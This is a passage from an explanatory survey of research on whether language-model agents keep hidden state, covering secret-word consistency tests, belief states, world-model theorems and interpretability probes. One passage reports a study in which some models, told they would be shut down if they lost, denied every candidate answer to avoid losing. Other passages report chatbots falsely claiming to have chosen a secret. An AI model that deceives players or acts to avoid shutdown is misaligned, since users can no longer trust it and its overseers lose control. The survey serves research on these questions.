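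The superposition host usually fails this test because it picks a new word in every copy. If exactly five words remain possible, it answers yes to each with probability 1/5, so its chance of passing is $\frac{1}{5} \times \left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^4$, or about 8%. The chance is smaller if more words are possible. The "apple" agent passes every time, so the test shows whether a secret is the same in every copy but not whether the agent stored or recomputed it.

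The researchers ran the test on two tasks, Hangman and the Diagnosis Simulator, in which the agent plays a patient with a hidden illness and answers yes-or-no questions about symptoms. They used four open models (GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, and Qwen3 32B and 235B) and ran each combination of task, model and agent type 50 times.

The plain agents received only the public conversation, without their reasoning from earlier turns. Four other agents added memory systems that store and retrieve facts from conversations. Another type kept all of its hidden reasoning. The last two types had a short private note. In one, the model decided when to edit the note. In the other, a fixed workflow updated the note through a separate call after every reply, which could use the model's reasoning for that turn. The table gives the percentage of consistent runs. For the two types with notes, it covers the version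 in which the model rewrites the note in full.

| Agent | Hangman, all four models | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2–12 | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Retrieval memory, four systems | 0–14 | 0–4 | 2–50 | 8–20 | 6–28 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 82–98 | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Note, model decides when to edit | 12–78 | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
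| Note, fixed workflow | 76–100 | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The Hangman pattern also held for GPT-OSS 120B when the researchers forked the game after two, six or eight turns. The stored records show why retrieval did not help. In one game, a system called Mem0 had saved the rules and the player's guesses, such as "h", but not the secret word. In another, the workflow agent's note contained the secret word, "puzzle". These notes were usually under 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much context.

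The Diagnosis Simulator results are weaker and harder to explain. With Qwen3 32B, no type of agent exceeded 20%. This model often named the illness in the conversation, which counts as a failure even if it sticks to the same illness throughout. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and openness caused this, though they did not test it. With GPT-OSS 120B, Mem0 reached 50% and the plain model 26%. This model strongly favored sarcoidosis, so it may sometimes have given the same answer in several copies without having stored it.

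In the experiment, these plain models did not reliably recompute a secret, and a private record usually helped. The "apple" agent, however, is a counterexample to the claim that every agent needs such a record.

### How agents fail without a record

Baldelli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure besides giving the secret away. An agent may accept both its revealed word and others, deny the revealed word but accept a different one, or deny every candidate. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied every candidate, especially in the Diagnosis Simulator. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the Diagnosis Simulator, but in Hangman it often accepted several words.

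Denying every candidate can look like lying. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) treats this behaviour as deception in a game of twenty questions that is forked into copies. The model must write its selected object in every reply, in a field separate from its answer to the player, and the copies include these earlier replies. Without a threat, none of the three models tested denied every object. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. A missing record cannot easily explain this increase, because each model wrote down its object in both conditions. Baldelli's plain agents had no such record, so the same behaviour in them is poor evidence of an intention to deceive.

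Even so, these agents say something false when they claim to have chosen a word. On November 25, 2025, Baldelli and colleagues started a game of Hangman in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three played along and answered whether the word contained an "A". When asked directly whether the word was written anywhere they could see, all three said it was not.

### When the interface keeps the reasoning

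The summary of Gemini 3's reasoning in that game shows how a model can lose its secret word between turns. At the first turn, Gemini chose "GALAXY". When the player asked about the letter "A", the secret in its reasoning was "JUNGLE", and Gemini said there was no "A". It had written down its first choice, but that choice apparently did not reach the next call.

Some interfaces now keep the reasoning between turns. An agent that uses one is no longer public-only, because its input contains text that the player cannot see, so the theorem does not apply. Two runs can look identical to the player but have different secret words in their reasoning, and each can answer guesses according to its own word. This is why the agents that kept all their reasoning did well at Hangman.

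Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes its secret there and then uses it. In another game that Mozer and colleagues report, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The player then guessed 42, and Gemini answered "lower" again. Mozer and colleagues say that the 42 was still in the model's input, which would make this a failure to use a stored secret. If the interface had instead dropped the reasoning, as the switch from "GALAXY" to "JUNGLE" suggests it did in Baldelli's game, the secret was missing from the input.

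Current products can still fail to keep to a secret choice. On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice, which claimed each time to have picked a number. It contradicted itself in all five, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the experimenter guessed it, ChatGPT said that only two digits were correct. When asked for its number at the end of each game, ChatGPT gave one in all but one game, and each number contradicted at least four of its earlier answers. In the remaining game, it said it had forgotten. Five games on one account are a small sample, and OpenAI does not document whether the voice product keeps its reasoning between turns.

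Kocakir and Ugurdag propose keeping the secret outside the model. A server draws the number, and ordinary code compares each guess with it. Before the first guess, the server publishes a hash, a fingerprint computed from the number and a long random string. At the end, it reveals the number and the string so the player can recompute the hash and check that the number never changed. The model only reads out the results and doesn't see the number until the game is over.

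## Belief states, world models and what competence requires

An agent usually can't see all of its environment and has to infer the hidden part from clues. Suppose an agent looks after a server. It can't see directly whether the server is up, but it can send a ping, a short message that a working server normally answers. Pings sometimes get lost, so one unanswered ping doesn't prove that the server is down.

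### Estimating what the agent can't see

The standard description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As Nayebi sets it out, a POMDP has finite sets of hidden states, actions and observations, and three kinds of probability:

- The initial distribution gives the chance of each state at the start.
- The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
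- The observation function $Z(o \mid s)$ gives the chance of observation $o$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Adding a goal or a reward makes the process a decision problem. The environment is fully observed if every observation identifies the state exactly.

The belief state $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$, given the agent's whole history of actions and observations. After a new action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

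$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)}.$$

The sum over $s$ gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $Z$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Say the server is up with probability 0.9 at the start. A ping fails with probability 0.1 if the server is up and 0.95 if it is down (occasionally another machine answers in its place). Pinging doesn't change the server, so after one failed ping the probability that it is up is

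$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.09}{0.185} \approx 0.49.$$

A second failed ping lowers the probability that the server is running to 0.09. The agent now sends a restart command, which revives a down server with probability 0.8 and leaves a running one running. The new probability is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.82. This rise comes entirely from what the agent knows about restarts, not from an observation. If the next ping gets an answer, the probability rises to 0.99.

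The belief state fits the general definition of state because the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation together determine the new belief. The agent can therefore forget the individual pings. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates a standard result: an agent that has the exact belief state and knows the transition, observation and reward probabilities can predict its future observations and work out the best action for any reward that depends on the hidden state. This shows that a belief state is enough, but not that a competent agent must have one.

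### Logs, beliefs and world models

After the restart, the server agent's log reads "ping failed, ping failed, restart sent". The agent's belief is that the server is up with probability 0.82. Its world model includes the estimate that a restart brings a down server back up 80% of the time. The log records what has happened, the belief describes the server's likely current state, and the world model predicts what an action would lead to. A planning program can use a world model to compare actions before taking any of them.

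Different logs can produce the same belief. One failed ping and one answered ping, in either order, leave the probability that the server is up at 0.94. The belief also depends on how often pings get lost, so the same log can produce different beliefs. If the network loses half of all pings to a working server, two failed pings leave the probability at 0.71, compared with 0.09 at the earlier loss rate. An agent that stores its log perfectly can therefore still have the wrong belief if it misjudges the loss rate.

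Researchers use "world model" in several ways. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within some bound. The paper distinguishes this from a representation of the environment's current state, which other researchers also call a world model. A network that encodes where the pieces stand on a board represents the current state, but to have a world model in the paper's stricter sense, it must also predict how a move would change the board.

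Kim points out that information useful for prediction may not be enough for choosing actions. Suppose the agent read at step 3 that the server holds unsaved data. The data doesn't affect pings, so a memory built only to predict pings can drop that fact. An agent with that memory may then restart the server and destroy the data.

### Can the world serve as its own model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations. According to Richens and colleagues, he held that the world is its own best model and that a loop of perceiving and acting can produce intelligence by itself. A server agent built this way would ping the server, restart it whenever a ping failed, and remember nothing. With the probabilities above, the server would already be up about half the times this agent restarted it after a first failed ping. Whether that matters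 depends on how disruptive a restart is.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) seems to support the opposite view. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In the version given by *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), a regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible and no simpler regulator does so. Roughly, this means that a fixed rule must assign one action to each state of the system, so the regulator's behaviour copies the system's, perhaps in less detail.

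Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves very little. Under strong assumptions, it shows only that the best policy is deterministic, and the supposed model may be a rule that picks the same action in every state. For example, if a server always recovers without help, an agent that always waits regulates it perfectly. Under the theorem, that agent counts as a model of the server, though the agent has no information about the server.

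Later versions of the good regulator theorem apply more widely but make weaker claims about the agent. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, says that the original theorem has only been proved in limited settings and offers a probabilistic version. In this version, the more a regulator reduces the complexity of a system's output, the stronger the evidence that the two share information. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer need not interpret it that way, and the environment in the interpretation may differ from the real one.

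### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy, but nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

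The agent receives goals made of subgoals in a fixed order, such as "bring the server up, then eventually copy the disk". A goal can also be a set of such sequences, any one of which the agent may complete. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

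The proof extracts the transition probabilities from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that a status light now shows the agent whether the server is up, and that a researcher wants to find out how likely a restart is to revive a down server. The researcher gives the agent this goal:

- press the green button, then restart the server from its down state 25 times, with **at most** $k$ successes; or
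- press the red button, then do the same with **more than** $k$ successes.

The agent can't make a restart more likely to work, so its only important choice is which button to press first. If restarts work 80% of the time, the probability of more than 19 successes in 25 is 0.62, so the best agent presses red when $k$ is 19. The probability of at most 20 successes is 0.58, so it presses green when $k$ is 20. The researcher sees the agent switch at $k = 20$ and estimates the probability that a restart works as 20/25, or 0.8. The agent doesn't have to carry out a single restart, because the researcher needs only its first button press for each value of $k$.

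A weaker agent gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 0.1 the agent must still switch at 20, because pressing the worse button at 19 or 20 would cost it more than a tenth of its chances. With a failure rate of 0.4 it could switch at 19, 20 or 21, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. In general, if $P$ is the true transition probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

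Each of the 25 attempts takes two subgoals, and the button adds one more, so the depth is 51. With $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105.

Under this bound, longer goals can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same bound of 0.105 if it keeps to that rate for goals up to depth 451. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a restart corrupts the disk with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.021, about twice that probability, so the agent could treat the risk as zero and still satisfy the theorem's conditions.

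Richens and colleagues also prove that purely myopic agents, which optimize only for the state immediately after their next action, need no such model. To bring the server up in one step, a myopic agent only has to rank restarting above waiting, whether a restart works 80% or 8% of the time. Its choices are compatible with any value for any single transition probability.

These results suggest that Brooks was right about facts an agent can observe when it needs them, but wrong about outcomes it must predict before acting. An agent that can always check the status light doesn't need to remember whether the server is up. But the light can't show what would happen over the next 25 restarts, and the agent must choose a button before it can try any. If it could experiment first, it could learn the probability from the world, but it would then have a world model by the time it chose.

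Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals up to depth 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 with the shortest records and 0.034 with the longest. The agents had no chance of success on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the method still worked because they did well on average. However, these agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that a researcher can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without one would acquire one.

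### Weaker assumptions and partial knowledge

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum depth in advance, but it undermines the idea that deeper goals would eventually reveal an imperfect agent's world in full detail. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember earlier steps, as most language-model agents do.

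Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may know exactly what happens when it logs in or submits an order but be wrong about pages it never needs. For goals that isolate one transition, they prove an error bound with one term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and another that depends on the failure rate. The earlier bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it is suited to auditing an agent in a known environment.

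Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average. The agent may fail badly at some goals, and may choose at random, as long as its average regret is low. Regret here is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The proof treats each choice as a bet on one of two outcomes whose probabilities are $\tfrac12 + m$ and $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent backs the less likely outcome with probability $w$, its regret is

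$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

After two failed pings, for example, the next ping fails with probability 0.87, so $m$ is 0.37 and the regret is about $0.85w$. An agent whose regret on this bet is at most 0.1 backs the wrong outcome at most 12% of the time. When a bet is close to even, $m$ is near zero and low regret is almost no evidence of what the agent knows.

Under partial observability, an agent's bets on whether an event will happen don't fully reveal its predictions, even if it bets perfectly. An agent that thinks the next ping will fail with probability 0.6 bets on failure, and so does one that thinks 0.9. Nayebi shows that a researcher can tell them apart by varying the alternative, for instance by letting the agent bet either on a failed ping or on a lottery that pays out 70% of the time. With enough such lotteries, the researcher can approximately recover the predictions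 of an agent whose average regret is low.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the original kind of goal and shows that the transition probabilities are still recoverable when the agent acts partly at random and can't see the state. The failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent that flipped a coin between the two buttons would qualify, and its choices would reveal nothing about those probabilities. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 for the same values as before (25 attempts, $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$). Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents that see the state, goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals at which the agent must be competent.

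An agent must know about states it can't tell apart because the goals refer to the true states, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. After its first choice, moving at random is as good as anything else, and it uses all its knowledge in that choice. Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails for goals that refer only to observations. If every state looks the same, an agent can achieve all such goals without knowing anything about the underlying states. The conclusion may also fail if achieving a goal slowly counts for less, because random movement would then no longer be optimal.

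### Interventions and counterfactuals

Restarts and outages might usually occur together in old server logs only because operators restart servers that are already failing. A model trained to predict the logs can learn this correlation and wrongly predict that restarting a healthy server will bring it down. Kim makes the general point that, without further assumptions or interventions, predicting what usually follows what does not identify the effects of actions.

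An intervention sets an action from outside, regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places questions about interventions on a second level, above questions about correlations, and an agent that chooses its own actions faces these second-level questions. Nayebi shows that the probabilities recovered from a competent agent approximate the effects of interventions, provided that choosing an action in the environment amounts to setting it from outside.

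Pearl's third level consists of counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in the same situation if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of interventions does not settle these in general. The proof uses two tiny models, which one can picture as two kinds of server. In both, a hidden coin toss decides what happens after a crash:

- The first server comes back up on heads and stays down on tails, whether the agent waits or restarts it.
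- The second does the same if the agent waits, but a restart reverses the result, so it comes up on tails and stays down on heads.

Waiting and restarting each work half the time on both kinds of server. Suppose the agent waits and the server comes up, so the coin landed heads. If the agent had restarted the server instead, the first kind would still have come up and the second would have stayed down. No number of trials can distinguish the two kinds, because the agent can take only one of the actions after each toss. An agent that did perfectly on every goal in these theorems could still be unable to tell whether its last restart made any difference.

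Richens and colleagues describe another gap. If a disk and a server always fail in the same step, the transition probabilities don't show whether one failure causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing this. But if someone changed the environment, for example by installing a better disk, the agent would need to know.

### When an agent has to remember

With a status light, the agent can check the server's state whenever it needs to, but if it only has pings, it has to remember some of its history. Nayebi calculates a lower bound on the agent's regret if it forgets too much. Suppose the latest ping failed. The next one will fail with probability 0.15 if the ping before the latest was answered, and with probability 0.87 if that ping also failed. An agent that remembers only the latest ping must bet the same way in both cases. When the two cases are equally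 common, its average regret is at least 0.41, however it bets.

An agent may remember more than its bets require. But Nayebi proves that if two agents do well on the same bets and remember only what those bets require, they must make the same distinctions between histories, even if one stores words and the other stores numbers.

Yamin and colleagues study agents that work in several environments, which they call domains, without being told which one they are in. Suppose two data centres look identical, but the labels of the main server and the backup are swapped in one of them, so the command that restarts the main server in one restarts the backup in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each by the time it sends the command.

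The theorem measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the agent's memory in domains 1 and 2, the distance is at least

$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}.$$

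Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far the agent's expected reward may fall below the optimum, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the loss from choosing the wrong action at the decisive moment. Every near-optimal agent reaches that moment, at step $t_i$, with probability at least $\rho$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent loses at most 0.02 overall, the wrong command loses 0.5, the agent reaches the decision at step 10 with probability at least 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Each $\eta$ is then about 0.055, and the distance is at least 0.89. If the two data centres were equally likely, an observer using the best rule could identify the data centre from the agent's memory at that step alone at least 94% of the time. If the agent could lose up to 0.2 overall, the bound would be zero and the theorem would not constrain the agent's memory.

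Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, and one of the two domains swaps the commands for "up" and "down". Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time, less than the 50% they would have reached by always choosing the same arm. Agents with a recurrent network succeeded 75 to 78% of the time, and agents that received the last three steps as input succeeded 88% of the time. A recurrent agent that was told the domain also reached only 78%, which suggests that training limited the recurrent agents more than missing information did.

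The researchers also trained probes to read the domain from the agents' activations at the fork. When an agent first arrived there, nothing in the corridor had revealed the domain, and the probes did no better than chance. Once agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probes were right at least 97% of the time.

### Applying the theorems to language-model agents

A language-model agent with its full transcript in the prompt satisfies the memory theorems without computing a belief state. The theorems apply to any function of the history, and the simplest such function keeps everything, so two different histories always leave different memories. The three-step window in ForkWorld worked for the same reason. The theorems become informative when the harness compacts the transcript. If the summary keeps only "last ping failed", the agent is in the same position as the agent whose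 average regret is at least 0.41.

Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee success, because an agent may ignore what its memory contains, as Gemini did with its secret number 42.

The word "contain" suggests more about the inside of a network than the world-model theorems establish. If a very large table listed the right first action for every goal, a researcher could work out from it that restarts succeed 80% of the time, even though no entry contains that figure and the table makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because a network computes its choices from its activations, the information must affect the activations somehow, but it could be spread over the network's responses to many different goals. Finding an explicit belief state or world model takes experiments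 on the network itself, and researchers have found the geometry of belief states in the activations of some trained transformers.

The policy also belongs to the whole agent, not just the model's weights. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current agents as partial and scattered across prompts, weights, databases, tools and the code that controls the loop. The 80% figure might come from a maintenance manual that the harness adds to each prompt. Deleting the manual might then remove that part of the agent's world model without changing the weights.

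No one has shown that a particular language-model agent meets the competence premises. Agents that repair software or manage servers work in environments with vast numbers of states, where other people make changes and transition probabilities shift. A high benchmark score is an average over tasks that seldom include choices such as "at most 19 successes or more than 19". A researcher could give an agent such choices in a small simulated environment and compare its first actions with the best ones. Good results would support conclusions about the transitions tested. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish situations its tasks never require it to tell apart.

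## Tracking change inside the network

Researchers have to examine a language model's activations to find out whether it kept a running total as it read the log or went back to the entries when someone asked for the stock count. Both methods can give a correct count, and the theorems about competent agents don't settle which one the model used.

### Board positions and belief states

An early attempt used Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, only to predict a legal next move, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still read the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a simple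 linear probe was enough if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than black or white.

The Othello model therefore had the current board in its activations and used it. But it could be working out the whole position afresh at every move rather than updating the previous one, since it can attend to all the earlier moves.

In Othello, the moves fully determine the position. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looks for belief states, which also have to represent uncertainty. The researchers trained small transformers on text from artificial sources whose hidden workings they knew, so they could calculate the correct belief after any sequence.

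One simple source prints a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the source is equally likely to be about to print its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either pair, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw "01" and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 if the reader saw "10". The two pairs lead to different belief states that give the same prediction for the next digit.

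The main experiment used a source with three hidden states. A belief about which state the source is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The transformer's residual stream had 64 numbers at each position, and linear regression found a plane in this 64-dimensional space where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any activations.

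Another source had 36 belief states, many of which shared the same next-digit prediction. Distances between the model's activations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they matched distances between next-digit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model was trained only to predict the next digit, yet its activations kept distinctions that matter only for later digits. For this source, the pattern was spread over several layers and was missing from the last one, which only has to produce the next digit.

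### A sum in place of a chain

Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, and each update needs the result of the one before. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it can't run such a chain. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer copes with the three-state source. They found that attention starts from the average belief $\pi$ and adds a separate correction for each token $z_i$ seen so far:

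$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(P(S_d \mid z_i) - \pi\big),$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$. Each correction is what that token would imply if it were the only one the model had seen. Older tokens count for less, because the source may have changed state since then. If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15 per step, a token's correction shrinks to 55% of its size with every step, and the attention weights in the trained model fell off at nearly this rate.

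The sum only approximates the result of Bayes' rule. Suppose each hidden state prints its own letter 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. After two As in a row, the sum gives a probability of 0.75 for state A, and Bayes' rule gives 0.73. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, while the correct value is 0.82. The feed-forward network that follows attention corrects most of this error by stretching and compressing the pattern so that it closely matches the true one.

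The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when the hidden state changes so often that the corrections must alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights are never negative, so one head can't produce these corrections. One-head models did represent the beliefs poorly in this case, while two-head models succeeded.

A belief state in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model updates that state step by step. This transformer represented a nearly correct belief state at every position, but attention computed most of it from the original tokens each time.

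### Reordering five objects

Adding up corrections works when each observation contributes more or less separately, but not when the effect of one event depends on all the earlier ones, as when someone keeps swapping cups. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies models trained on this kind of problem. The model reads a series of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and must give the order after each instruction. Five objects have 120 possible orders.

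Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, which the researchers fine-tuned on sequences of 100 rearrangements. Before looking inside, they listed methods that a transformer might use and worked out what probes and activation patching should find for each. In a sequential method, every layer applies one more rearrangement. An associative method relies on the fact that neighbouring rearrangements can be combined first:

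$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4).$$

"Swap the first two, then swap the last two" is equivalent to a single rearrangement, which one can work out without knowing where any object is. The first layer combines rearrangements into pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and the third combines fours into eights. After $l$ layers, a position covers up to $2^l$ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100.

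The trained models matched the associative method. The share of steps at which a probe could read the correct order grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, whereas a sequential method would have made it grow steadily. For the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement and then restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. The length they had to restore to bring back the original answer also grew exponentially with the layer's depth.

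Some models used a variant that first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the associative method to choose among the rest. In these models, probes could read the odd-or-even feature from early layers, and some attention heads attended mainly to the instructions that change it. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models without the odd-or-even step generally did better on longer sequences, but in both groups accuracy fell steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to that of the training sequences.

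Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating in any model. They point out that their tests can rule out methods but can't prove that a model follows one exactly. In the associative method, the intermediate layers mostly contain the combined effects of stretches of instructions. The resulting order appears only once a stretch reaches back to the first instruction.

### Looking up the contents of a box

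*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined general language models that had no special training for the task. Its main results come from CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming. A typical problem, slightly simplified, starts with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, a jar in Box 2 and a hat in Box 3. Three instructions follow: "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2", and one that moves the apple to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the next words.

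The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. A model that updated a representation of the world would already represent the contents of every box before the last sentence. Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict which box each object was in from the activations at the final "the". For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Other probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, were right nearly 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. Even allowing for the difference in difficulty between the two tasks, the model seems to work out the contents of only the box in question.

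The model might still have processed the changes to Box 1 one by one in successive layers. If so, the performance of probes for the box's earlier contents should have peaked in earlier layers than that of probes for its final contents. Instead, both peaked at around the same depth.

Tang and colleagues then traced how the watch gets into the answer.

1. In early layers, attention heads at the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1" record where in the text the object for that box is.
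2. In middle layers, heads at the "1" in the question look back to the earlier "1" and copy this location.
3. Other heads pass the location on to the final "the".
4. In later layers, heads at "the" attend to that location, find "watch" and make it more likely as the next word.

The model handles removal differently. When it processes "Remove the jar from Box 2", it adds a tag to its activations at the word "jar", which later makes "jar" a less likely answer. But the tag in effect marks the jar as gone from every box. This never matters in the original test because it has only one object of each kind. However, if the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3, the hat stays where it is, but the tag should make the model leave it out of Box 3.

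Tang and colleagues wrote 300 problems for each of three such cases and also gave them to the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

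Erasing the tag from CodeLlama's activations brought the object back in 66% of failures in the first case, 73% in the second, and only 24% in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model almost never failed in the third case, so the weakness doesn't affect all models equally.

The tag is also another example of information that a model contains but doesn't use. Probes detected that an object had left a particular box even more accurately at the box number than at the object's name. But erasing the information at the box number did not make the model treat the object as still in the box. If the model had used this information, it would have avoided the first two errors.

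### Why the two studies differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the tasks explains the difference. In the boxes problem, every correct answer appears in the text as a word, so the model only needs to pick out the right words, whereas the final order in the rearrangement task appears nowhere in the input. Training probably matters too. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the state after every instruction, while a general language model is trained to predict ordinary text, where the next word rarely depends on tracking something like the contents of seven boxes.

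The models in both studies work on many parts of the text in parallel. Neither study found a model that takes the previous state, applies one change and passes the result on. The models differ in whether they combine the changes or look up words.

A probe that fails at one position may have missed information stored elsewhere or in a complicated form. Tang and colleagues also checked several other positions, and the errors they predicted make their explanation more convincing. A probe can also succeed by doing the tracking itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) used short stories in which people pick up objects and carry them between rooms. A simple linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, located objects correctly 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder, which worked out who held each object and kept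 its own record from one sentence to the next, reached 98.1%. But that decoder reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the raw word vectors of each sentence, before the language model had processed them, so its high score came from its own record-keeping rather than the model's.

### How depth runs out

Mozer and colleagues argue that transformers avoid step-by-step updating because their structure limits how many updates they can make. Suppose a model follows the general update rule $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, and the state $s_{t-1}$ first becomes available in the output of layer 5. Attention in layer 6 can read that output and combine it with the new input $x_t$, but layer 5 can't, because each layer reads only what the layers below it have produced. The new state $s_t$ therefore appears in layer 6 at the earliest, the next one in layer 7, and so on. A 12-layer model that works this way runs out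 of layers after about 12 updates.

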